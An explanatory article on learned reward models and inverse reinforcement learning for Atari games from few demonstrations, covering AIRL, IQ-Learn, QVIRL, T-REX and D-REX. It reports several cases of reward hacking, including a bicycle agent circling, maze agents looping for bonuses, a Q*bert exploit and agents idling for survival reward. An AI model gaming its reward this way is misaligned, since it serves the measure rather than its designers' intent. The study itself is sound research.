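# When learned reward models help or fail in high-dimensional games with limited demonstrations

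## What a learned reward is and how it joins a game's own reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Most games supply this number themselves, as a change in score or a win at the end. A reward model is another way to produce it. The model is a function, usually a neural network, that researchers fit to data about how people or expert programs play and then use to score what the agent does. Researchers use one when the game's own reward is too infrequent to learn from or leaves out something they care about. However, training pushes the agent towards whatever earns a high score, including states the model scores highly by mistake, and a model fitted to only a few recorded games may make many such mistakes.

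### Rewards in a small maze

Take a maze game. The agent stands on one square of a grid and moves one square up, down, left or right each turn. Reaching the exit pays 10 and ends the game, and nothing else pays anything. The *state* is whatever about the position matters for what happens next, here just the agent's square. An *action* is one of the four moves. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The *return* is the sum of rewards over a game, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1:

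return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, an agent five moves from the exit that walks straight there gets nothing for four moves and 10 on the fifth, for a return of 10 × 0.99⁴, or about 9.61. If it takes a hundred extra moves first, the return drops to about 3.5. Because many games involve chance, the best policy is the one with the highest average return. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same set-up and points out that the states, the actions and the rules of movement come with the environment, but somebody has to design the reward.

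The *environment reward* is the number that the game itself gives the agent. In the maze this reward is *sparse*, which means it arrives rarely or only at the end. Poker's reward is also sparse. *Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026) notes that a player generally learns the result only when the hand is over. An agent that starts out moving at random in the maze may take a very long time to find the exit, and when it does, it has little evidence of which moves mattered. A *dense* reward, which arrives every few steps, seems to solve this.

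A dense reward need not be informative. In cart-pole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the environment gives +1 at every step until the pole falls. This reward is dense by the definition above, but for most of the game it gives the agent little help in telling which pushes were good. Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count it as sparse because it almost never changes.

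A dense reward can also encourage the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider to reach a goal, rewarding it for driving towards the goal but not punishing it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their own account, which is reproduced in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). Circling earned reward because the agent gained some whenever it moved towards the goal and was not penalised for moving away. This is usually called *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended goal.

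### Fitting a reward to recorded play

A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states, and usually actions, from a human or a trained agent. The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, without a reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is near-optimal, then trains an agent on that function. Researchers hope the learned reward will still give sensible scores in states the expert never visited, where behavioural cloning has no expert actions to copy.

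Inferring a reward from recorded play is difficult because many rewards explain the same play. Suppose the recording shows an expert walking straight to the maze's exit. A reward of 10 at the exit explains that, as does a reward of 20 or a small reward for every step that brings the exit closer. A reward of zero everywhere also explains it, since every policy is then equally good (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*). Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

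More recordings do not remove this ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what remains undetermined with unlimited data. In one of their cases, the expert sometimes makes mistakes, choosing each action with a probability that grows exponentially with how good the action is. Two kinds of change to the reward would leave this expert's behavior the same. One shifts reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average, and the other adds any term of the "potential" form described below. An expert who always plays perfectly leaves the reward even less determined, because perfect play shows which action is best but not by how much.

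So IRL needs a rule for choosing among the candidate rewards. A popular method, maximum-entropy IRL, assumes that the probability of a whole game is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and picks the reward that makes the recorded games most likely. Turning those exponentials into probabilities requires dividing by their sum over every possible game, and a video game has far too many possible games to sum over.

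*Adversarial IRL* (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, gets round that sum with a classifier. The classifier, or discriminator, looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability that the pair came from the expert and not from the agent:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / [exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)]

Here f(s,a), which training adjusts, is a neural network's score for taking action a in state s. The exponential makes the score positive. The term π(a|s) is the known probability that the agent's current policy gives to that action. Training repeats a cycle in which the agent plays some games, the discriminator learns to separate the agent's moves from the expert's, and the agent then trains on a reward computed from D.

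That reward is log D − log(1 − D). Since D/(1 − D) equals exp(f)/π, it simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). For example, if f is 0 and the agent chooses the move a quarter of the time, then D = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and the reward is log 4, about 1.39. The move looks more like the expert's than the agent's, so the reward encourages the agent to make it more often. The second term, −log π, is larger for actions the policy seldom takes, which maintains some exploration. Once the agent plays just like the expert, D is one half everywhere and is no use as a reward, but Fu and colleagues show that f ends up equal to the advantage of each action, which is how much better or worse the action is than the best policy's average from the same state.

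An advantage is a valid reward, but it depends on the game that produced it. If pressing "right" on some square led towards the exit, f rewards pressing "right" there. If the controls are then swapped, f still rewards "right", which now leads away from the exit. Fu and colleagues found cases in their experiments where such a reward merely encouraged mimicry of the expert after the environment had changed.

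People can also supply a reward without playing at all. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed raters two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They fitted the reward with a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

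R₁ is the sum of the model's rewards over the steps of clip 1, and R₂ is the same sum for clip 2. If the sums are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a rater picks clip 1 is about 73%. If they are equal, it is 50%. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert a gap in points into a probability of winning. Training adjusts the reward network to maximize the predicted probability of the raters' actual choices. Christiano and colleagues also assume that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs.

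### Adding a learned reward to the score

An *auxiliary reward* is any reward that researchers add to the environment reward during training, whether they learned it from data or wrote it by hand. The usual way is a weighted sum:

r = r_env + w·r_learned

The weight w sets how much the learned reward counts. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes adding a learned reward to the game's reward from replacing the game's reward outright. Adding keeps the game's reward in the training signal. If the learned reward replaces it, nothing in training corrects the reward model's errors, and an agent that does well on the learned reward may do badly on the game's own, a danger that Silue and colleagues raise for AIRL.

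A learned reward can change the best policy for the worse even when the environment reward stays in the sum. Suppose that in the earlier maze, with the exit five moves away, a reward model adds 0.5 for every step spent near a demonstrated route. With w = 1, the direct walk earns 9.61 from the exit and about 2.45 in bonuses, or roughly 12.06 in all. An agent that circles near the route forever earns 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + …, which is 0.5/(1 − 0.99), or 50. The best policy is now to stay in the maze forever, even though the demonstrations were fine and it was reasonable to treat being near the route as a good sign.

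A smaller weight helps. In this maze, heading for the exit is again the better choice once w falls below about 0.2, however far away the exit is. But calculating that threshold required knowing both rewards exactly, which nobody does when the learned reward is a neural network in a real game. A learned reward also has no natural scale. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) rescaled its learned reward every 100,000 steps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, a value chosen by trial and error.

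The learned reward's zero point is also arbitrary. Adding 0.1 to the reward at every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the Bradley-Terry prediction doesn't change and comparing such clips can't reveal the difference. But in a game that ends, an extra 0.1 per step is worth 10 to an agent that never finishes, which equals the reward for reaching the maze's exit. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the general point that per-step bonuses can favour longer play in games that terminate.

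### The potential-based form

There is a way to add a reward without this temptation. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the best policy stays the same if the added reward has the form

F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the move, s' the state after it, and Φ, the *potential*, any function that gives a number to each state. The agent gets paid for the change in potential and not for the potential itself. Over a whole game the added rewards, with their discounts, are

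[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, and so on. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, and a final term that discounting shrinks to zero if play never ends.

To apply this to the maze's reward model, let Φ be 0.5 near the demonstrated route and 0 elsewhere, including at the exit. A step along the route then gives 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005, and circling forever adds up to −0.005/0.01 = −0.5. Walking straight out gives −0.005 on each of four steps and −0.5 on the final one, which also totals exactly −0.5 after discounting. The bonus that made circling worth 50 now adds the same −0.5 to every possible game, so leaving by the exit totals 9.11, against −0.5 for circling. The agent still learns from the demonstrations because straying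 from the route immediately gives −0.5 and returning gives 0.495, even before it has ever seen the exit.

Klassen sets out, step by step, the proof that this works in general. Q(s,a) is the best return available after taking action a in state s. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines Q and rearranging gives the defining equation for the game with F added. So each action's value in the new game is Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

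Some conditions come with it. The potential must be zero at states where the game ends, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses, though it may otherwise be as wrong as you like. If the maze had a pit beside the route that ended the game, and the model gave the pit a potential of 0.5, then falling in would spare the agent the final charge, and dying would carry a small premium. A neural network will not output zero at such states by itself, so the programmer has to impose it. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the game, any other kind of addition may lead to a worse policy. (Multiplying the reward by a positive constant is harmless.)

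None of this ensures faster learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by drawing exploration away from the useful parts of the game. Bahrpeyma reviews Wiewiora's result that, for simple agents that keep a table of values, adding F is equivalent to starting the table at Φ instead of at zero. The potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, and a good guess speeds up learning.

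Suay and colleagues tested this with a potential learned from human demonstrations by IRL. In a maze where totals were negative, so that closer to zero is better, the ordinary learner accumulated about −151,500 over training and the learner with the potential about −93,600. The learner with the potential did much worse in its first game, scoring around −8,000 against −3,700, but by the last game the two did not differ significantly. This roughly fits the theorem, since the potential changed the course of learning but led to a similar result. Theory and practice match less closely with neural networks. Bahrpeyma cites experiments in which adding a constant to the potential measurably changed how well the method worked, even though it should not affect the best policy.

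The guarantee is a drawback when the game's own score is a poor measure of what the designers want, because a potential-based reward leaves that objective in place. Researchers who want the learned reward to change the agent's goal have to give up the guarantee.

### Count and coverage

The reliability of a reward model's scores depends on the number of recordings in its training data and also on their *coverage*, which is how well they include the states the trained agent will reach and the actions it will take. For example, a thousand recordings of the same opening moves cover almost nothing of the middle of the game.

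Suppose 20 yes/no features describe a game's situations, such as whether a door is open or the agent has a key. That makes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible situations, and a set of 1,000 distinct recorded states contains fewer than 0.1% of them. Many of the rest may never come up in play, so this percentage doesn't measure coverage. But an agent in training doesn't stay in the states the expert visited. It starts by acting clumsily and later seeks out states the model scores highly, so it may need scores for states that no recording includes. Bounds on *regret*, the true return lost by following a policy other than the best one, also depend on how well the recordings cover the states an agent may reach.

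A thousand states can be enough if the model finds the few features that matter. If only 3 of the 20 features affect the reward, there are 8 combinations to learn, and 1,000 evenly spread states would include each one about 125 times. Real games often have only a few features that matter, even when their inputs are large. The input from an Atari game consists of 28,224 numbers, but *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) points out that in Pong the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles, together with the score, are sufficient.

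Expert play covers some situations better than others, though. Demonstrations from a Pong expert who never misses contain no missed balls, while a beginner agent misses constantly. Comparisons can cover these misses because the clips can come from the agent's own current play. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering judgements during training improved results and stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

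Demonstrations can also fail to show which features matter. Suppose the expert in the maze always carries a lit torch on the way to the exit. A reward for nearing the exit and a reward for holding a lit torch both fit the recordings, and a thousand more recordings by the same expert would fit both equally well. To tell the two rewards apart, we would need a game in which the torch goes out, or one in which a player stands still with it burning.

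## Adversarial reward learning on Atari from eight expert trajectories

By 2018, programs trained on the game's own score could outplay people on about 70% of Atari games. That year, Tucker and colleagues pointed out that no inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method had reached human level on any of them. They tried to narrow the gap with adversarial IRL, which takes its reward from a discriminator. Their method had eight expert trajectories (recorded runs of play) per game and no access to the score. It mostly failed on Atari, for reasons that later methods have only partly addressed.

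### From 376 numbers to 28,224

Adversarial IRL had worked on simulated robots. One of the hardest of these simulations, Humanoid, describes its state with 376 numbers. An Atari agent normally receives the last four screens in greyscale, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers, about 75 times as many. The extra numbers give a classifier more ways to separate two sets of recordings, many of them unrelated to playing well.

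The rewards also differ. In robot tasks they usually change smoothly, for example with forward speed or distance from a goal. In a shooting game, a shot that touches the target scores and one that misses by a pixel doesn't, so the reward network has to give very different outputs for nearly identical screens.

A third difficulty arises when experts solve the same problem in two ways. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, and the expert swerves left in half the recordings and right in the other half. A crude reward learner scores both moves about equally because it has seen both in almost the same state. An agent trained on that reward has no reason to stick to one side. Suppose it has nine moves before impact and must end up at least five steps to either side. It easily clears the obstacle by always going left or always going right, but if it tosses a coin at each move, it gets clear only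 about 18% of the time. A useful reward would strongly favour "left" as soon as the agent is slightly to the left, but such sharp boundaries are harder for networks to represent.

### The training loop and three repairs

Tucker and colleagues built a baseline, CNN-AIRL, that runs the usual adversarial loop with convolutional networks, the standard kind for images. The agent played 1,024 steps in each cycle. The expert was a program they had trained on the real score.

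In this loop, the agent learns from a reward that changes every cycle, and the discriminator evaluates an agent that changes just as often. The baseline never beat random play on Atari, so the team made three changes.

They first trained the discriminator on the agent's last several batches of play instead of just the newest. With only the latest 1,024 steps to learn from, the discriminator could separate agent from expert by memorising details. If it confidently rejects everything the agent does, its reward doesn't distinguish better moves from worse ones. The change required no more expert play, which is harder to collect than agent play.

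The second change was to normalise the reward. The agent's learning algorithm compares each move with an estimate of the state's value, which is based on rewards from earlier versions of the discriminator. If an update raises every reward by 5, every recent move looks better than expected. The team therefore recentred and rescaled the rewards after each update, using the mean and standard deviation from the discriminator's latest training sample. They argued that neither operation changes the best policy. This is true of rescaling, but adding a constant can change the best policy, as with the extra 0.1 per step in the maze.

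Finally, they gave the discriminator a shorter description of the screen, produced by an autoencoder. This is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from that list. Ordinary autoencoders tended to leave the ball out when rebuilding Pong screens, because if the ball covers four of the screen's 7,056 pixels, omitting it barely affects the average error. The team's version relied on simple games having few colours. It estimated which class of object each pixel belonged to, and each class had its own typical shade. The rebuilt balls were much sharper, although the average error was about the same.

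The autoencoder was trained on frames of random play, so it needed no demonstrations. But random play seldom gets far into a game, and the team acknowledged that it probably missed many important states. The policy network still used the full image, since the agent can produce as many frames of its own play as training requires.

### Catcher and Enduro

Catcher is a very simple game in which a paddle collects falling blocks, scoring +1 for a catch and −1 for a miss. The best versions of the method came close to the expert. Most of the improvement came from the larger pool of agent play. The autoencoder didn't help, perhaps because the images are already simple. Results varied a lot for every version.

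Enduro, an Atari racing game, is much harder, with bends, collisions, and scenery that changes colour over time. The baseline scored zero, the same as random play. With the larger pool, the agent scored some points both with and without the autoencoder, while the expert scored over 400. The agents had learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars. The lack of crashes in the expert demonstrations can't fully explain this, because the discriminator also trained on the agent's own driving, which included crashes.

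### A discriminator that rejects the expert

Tucker and colleagues suspected that the discriminator was overfitting, or learning peculiarities of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. They tested this by showing it frames from new games by the same expert. A discriminator that guessed at random would label half of these frames as agent play. If it labels more than half that way, it has learned to recognise the particular recordings rather than the expert's way of playing. In Enduro, it might rely on the colour of the sky at a certain bend, and would then give a poor reward to an agent that drove exactly like the expert under a different sky.

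A larger pool of agent play sharply reduced these false rejections in both games but didn't eliminate them. The autoencoder had a bigger effect on Enduro, where a discriminator with compressed input and a pool of 1,024 frames rejected fewer expert frames than one with raw pixels and more than 16,000. Yet the size of the pool mattered more for how well the agent played. Overfitting to a small set of recordings was therefore a real problem, but fixing it wasn't enough to make the agent play Enduro well.

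Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain why this can get worse during training. At first, the discriminator can identify the agent by its bad play. As the agent improves, its play becomes harder to distinguish from the expert's, so the discriminator has to rely on the remaining differences, such as brightness or the position of an object irrelevant to the task. This makes the reward less informative.

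Their experiments used simulated robot arms rather than games, with 100 human demonstrations per task. They compared their method with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which is closely related to adversarial IRL. The GAIL agent could lift a block, but it failed when two irrelevant blocks were nearby. Randomly altering the training images was necessary but not sufficient to limit overfitting. It helped to also train the discriminator not to distinguish between the opening frames of expert and agent episodes, recorded before either had done anything purposeful. With this addition and a rule that ended episodes early once the agent began to succeed, their agents reached expert level on four tasks. Since the problem appeared even with 100 demonstrations, collecting somewhat more than eight would not necessarily have prevented it on Atari.

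### Adding a model of the game

Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Reward Shaping for Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments*, kept the adversarial loop and changed what the reward takes into account. Standard adversarial IRL can include a potential-based term, which depends on whichever state happened to come next. In a game with chance, one outcome can be misleading. Suppose a move leads to a state with potential 10 one time in ten, and otherwise to a state with potential 0. The learner sees either 10 or 0, when the average is 1. Zhan and colleagues train a second network to predict what follows each move and use the predicted average:

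reward = R(s,a) + γ·E[φ(s′)] − φ(s)

Here φ is the potential, and E is the average over possible next states s′. The same network also generates short simulated sequences of play as extra training for the agent.

On two Atari games, with 10 expert trajectories and 400,000 training steps, the method scored well above the older CNN-AIRL but below the expert. It scored 323 on Space Invaders, about 73% of the expert's 445.5, while CNN-AIRL scored 148. On BattleZone, a tank game, it scored 14,400, about 65% of the expert's 22,300, while CNN-AIRL scored 1,200.

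The spread was wide, however, at ±181.5 for the Space Invaders score and about ±5,600 for BattleZone. The new method also differed from CNN-AIRL in several ways, including a network that learns a compact description of the screen to predict the next screen. Zhan and colleagues tested some of these parts separately on a simulated hopping robot, where the new reward did well even without imaginary play, which mainly sped up learning. They report no such tests for Atari, so the better description of the screen may have contributed as much to the improvement there as the reward did.

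### Learning without an opponent

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, had already found a way to do without the discriminator. Their method trains a single network, Q(s,a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and includes a bonus for keeping the policy varied. The policy follows directly from Q:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a′)

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in that state. The value of the state is V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a′), and the reward is what remains after subtracting the discounted value of the next state:

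r = Q(s,a) − γV(s′)

For example, suppose a state has two actions with Q-values of 2 and 1. The policy picks the first about 73% of the time, and the state's value is about 2.31. If the first action leads to a state with a value of 1.5 and γ = 0.99, the action's reward is 2 − 0.99 × 1.5, or about 0.52.

Training adjusts Q to maximise

average over expert moves of [r − r²/(4α)] − (1 − γ) × average V at the start of the game

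The first term raises the reward for the expert's actions. The squared term stops rewards from growing without limit, and the constant α sets how strongly. The last term keeps the network from raising Q for every action, because that would raise V too. Each Q determines its own best policy, so there is no opponent to train. Garg and colleagues prove that the problem has a single best solution when Q can be any function. That guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, but the network's training target no longer shifts in response to an opponent.

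They gave the method 20 expert trajectories per Atari game, again from trained programs:

| Game | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 | 21 |
| Breakout | 320 | 376 |
| Space Invaders | 807 | 823 |
| BeamRider | 3,025 | 4,295 |
| Seaquest | 2,349 | 2,393 |
| Q*bert | 12,940 | 11,496 |

These agents play well, but it is less clear how good the learned rewards are. On Pong, the learned rewards had a correlation of only 0.67 with the game's real rewards, against 0.99 on the hopping robot. A reward with a modest correlation can still be right, since adding a potential-based term changes the rewards at individual steps without changing the best policy. But this reward would be a poor substitute for the Pong score for grading a new player. Garg and colleagues also note that the reward depends on how the game responds to each action, so it can't simply carry over to a modified game.

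*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) handles doubtful rewards by estimating how uncertain they are. Its method, QVIRL, also works through Q, but it gives each Q-value a mean and a standard deviation and tracks how the values vary together. From these it calculates a range of plausible rewards for every move. Training favours Q-values that make the expert's choices likely while keeping the implied rewards close to a prior, a starting assumption about what rewards look like.

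The method was compared with three others on two Atari games, with 20 expert trajectories each. AVRIL is an earlier method that also produces a range of rewards but only a single estimate of Q. The likelihood columns show how well each method predicted the expert's moves in five unseen games, and values nearer zero are better.

| Method | Pong score | Pong likelihood (log) | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders likelihood (log) |
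|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

QVIRL played about as well as IQ-Learn and predicted unseen expert moves much better, although the two methods calculate likelihood slightly differently. Its predictions were still not good. If these figures are averages per move, guessing uniformly at random among the six available actions would have scored about −1.79.

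The uncertainty estimates have better support in small grid mazes than on Atari, because a slower method can calculate the right answer for comparison in the mazes. The expert's recordings covered at most 25 of a maze's 64 squares. QVIRL's 90% ranges contained the true reward 90.1% of the time, compared with 52.1% for AVRIL's. Bajgar and colleagues report no equivalent check for Atari.

### Which obstacles remain

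Three things could have held back the 2018 agents: unstable training, too few recordings, and a poor representation of the screen. The clearest evidence about instability comes from Garg and colleagues, who gave every method in their Atari comparison 20 trajectories and the same network design. GAIL and another adversarial method, ValueDICE, were still near random after a million steps, while IQ-Learn scored much higher and levelled off after about 300,000. Since the data and network were the same, the training method seems to be the main cause of the gap. The comparison may somewhat understate what GAIL can do, because GAIL tends to learn slowly. Zhan and colleagues gave it ten million steps on the harder robot tasks and their own method one million.

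So IQ-Learn and QVIRL removed the adversarial source of instability, while the model-based method improved results without removing it. Training can still be unstable for other reasons. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) found IQ-Learn unstable on simulated robots with a single expert trajectory, and suggested an imprecise approximation of Q as a possible cause. This may matter less on Atari, where the method can sum exp Q exactly over a small set of actions, which isn't possible with a robot's continuous movements.

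Representation was not a barrier to playing well. IQ-Learn used an ordinary Atari network with no special autoencoder, and QVIRL trained its image network along with everything else. Learning a reward that depends on the right features is a separate problem, and for QVIRL some of the knowledge about what matters on the screen still came from people. Its Atari prior relies on hand-designed measures of how similar two screens are, including one for small patches and another for motion, and Bajgar and colleagues weighted these measures separately for each game.

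Later work addressed the shortage of data less than any other obstacle. The number of trajectories rose from 8 to 10 to 20, and *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes 5 to 20 episodes as the range that recent work on reducing demonstrations has reached. Twenty is already generous for an easy game like Pong, where behavioural cloning, which learns no reward, scored 19.1 with the same recordings, less than a point behind IQ-Learn and QVIRL. Learned rewards helped more on Space Invaders, where both methods scored at least 100 points higher than cloning. None of these Atari experiments varied the number of recordings, so they do not show whether the newer methods would have coped with the eight that CNN-AIRL had.

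## Outperforming the demonstrator on Atari from one life or a few ranked games

The methods in the previous section infer a reward under which the recorded play is near-optimal, which limits what an agent can learn from a poor player. Suppose the best recorded game of Breakout scores 32 points, which is far from optimal under the game's real reward. These methods then tend to favour a different reward, under which a 32-point game is near-optimal. Even an agent that maximises that reward perfectly has little reason to score higher.

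Two approaches have produced Atari agents that outscore the demonstrator without access to the game's score. One learns a reward from games ranked by quality, so the reward has to reflect what makes one game better than another. The other rewards the agent for reaching situations that a model fitted to the demonstration predicts badly. It is hard to tell how much the demonstrations contributed, because in some Atari games an agent can score well just by staying alive.

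### Ranking whole games

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX, a ranking method, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. For each Atari title, they recorded 12 full games by a partly trained program, using versions saved at intervals during training so that the recordings varied in quality. They ranked the 12 games by true score, which gives 66 pairs in which the higher-scoring game is known. T-REX uses only the screens and the ranking, not the player's actions or the size of the score gaps.

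Sixty-six examples are too few to train a network on images, so the team cut the games into 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long. Each snippet was given the rank of its game. Some of these labels are wrong, since a poor game can contain a good passage. The team also required the snippet from the better game to start no earlier than the one from the worse game. This improved results, probably because it favours rewards that rise as a game progresses.

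The team then fitted a reward network to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, treating the higher-ranked snippet in each pair as preferred. A reward of zero everywhere, which is consistent with any single recording, fits the pairs poorly because it gives both snippets an equal chance of being preferred. Finally, the team froze the reward network, mapped its output to the range 0 to 1, and trained a new agent on it for 50 million frames.

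| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, though each result is the best of three training runs. It scored zero on Hero, a maze game with several objectives. On Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. On Q*bert, the agent found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. The learned reward for Q*bert matched the true score poorly on other Q*bert games, so the agent's huge score is weak evidence that the reward was right.

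T-REX also learned from recordings of novice human players, beating the best of them on Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not on Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman. When online workers ranked the program's 12 demonstrations of each game, they agreed with the true order on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. Its score on Enduro, which had the least accurate rankings, fell from 587 points to almost zero.

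*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) offers some theory for why a few rankings can greatly narrow down the possible rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out the weights that would reverse it. A random comparison removes about half the remaining candidates, so seven would leave less than 1%. The 66 comparisons in T-REX are not independent, however, because in a ranked list of 12 games, the 11 comparisons between neighbours imply the other 55.

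The same paper proves that an agent will beat the demonstrator if

best possible return − demonstrator's return > e + 2m/(1 − γ)

Here m is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and e measures how far the situations the agent visits differ from those the best policy visits. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the right-hand side. Under this condition, a poor demonstrator is easier to beat. But m includes errors in states that no recording reached, so it is hard to tell from a small set of recordings whether the condition holds.

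### Making rankings with noise

D-REX, from the same team, doesn't need anyone to rank the games. It trains a behavioural clone on 10 unranked recordings. The clone then plays 20 games at each of five noise levels, choosing a random action 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. D-REX ranks these 100 games by noise, with the least noisy on top, and trains a reward as T-REX does. The reward tends to give positive weight to features that become rarer as noise increases and little weight to those that are equally common at every level.

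This relies on play getting worse as noise increases, which was nearly always true in the seven Atari games the team tested. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a method for recordings by players of mixed skill, argues that the assumption may fail in more complex settings. It also points out that both methods keep the reward fixed once the agent starts training, which can cause trouble when the agent reaches states outside the demonstrations.

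Squeezing the reward into the range 0 to 1 raises another concern. The reward is never negative, so the agent earns something for every step it survives and nothing after the game ends. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes this *survival bias* in adversarial methods. A common GAIL reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive. Even when D is one half, each step gives a reward of about 0.69, so the agent can gain by prolonging the game, as it did with the route bonus in the maze. The alternative, log D, is always negative, so the agent gains by ending the game quickly. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) traces both problems to the implicit reward of zero after the game ends. Learning a reward for that final state helps, but the 2020 paper notes that it doesn't handle tasks where some endings mean success and others failure.

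To find out whether D-REX had learned anything beyond survival, Brown and colleagues trained another agent without demonstrations, giving it a reward of +1 for every step and keeping the rest of the set-up the same.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
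| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

On Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, agents trained with the constant reward beat the best demonstration and reached about three-quarters of D-REX's score. Outscoring the demonstrator on these games is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned the demonstrator's goal. Enduro and Seaquest are better tests, because a player can make them last indefinitely by doing nothing. On those two games, agents trained with the constant reward scored almost nothing, while D-REX beat the best demonstration. On Space Invaders, too, only D-REX beat the best demonstration.

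To avoid the survival problem, D-REX added four recordings of a player doing nothing for 500 steps and ranked them last. Without these recordings, agents sometimes sat at the start screen collecting small rewards. The fix works, but it relies on the researchers' own knowledge that idling is bad.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, make use of how much noise separates two games as well as which has less. D-REX gives the same label to a comparison between 2% and 25% noise as to one between 2% and 100%. The newer method calculates a distance between the two noisy policies:

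distance = |ε₁ − ε₂| × (1 − 1/number of actions)

The ε values are the noise levels. With six actions, noise levels of 25% and 75% are about 0.42 apart. Training gives snippets from similar noise levels similar internal representations, and a ranking loss keeps the snippets in order. The method also uses a transformer that reads 20 steps together, so the reward for one step can depend on the steps around it.

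Li and colleagues assume that a larger distance between two policies means a proportionally larger gap in return. Their proof only gives an upper limit on that gap, so two very different policies could still earn the same return. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 20,000 times the largest reward multiplied by the greatest distance between the policies in any state.

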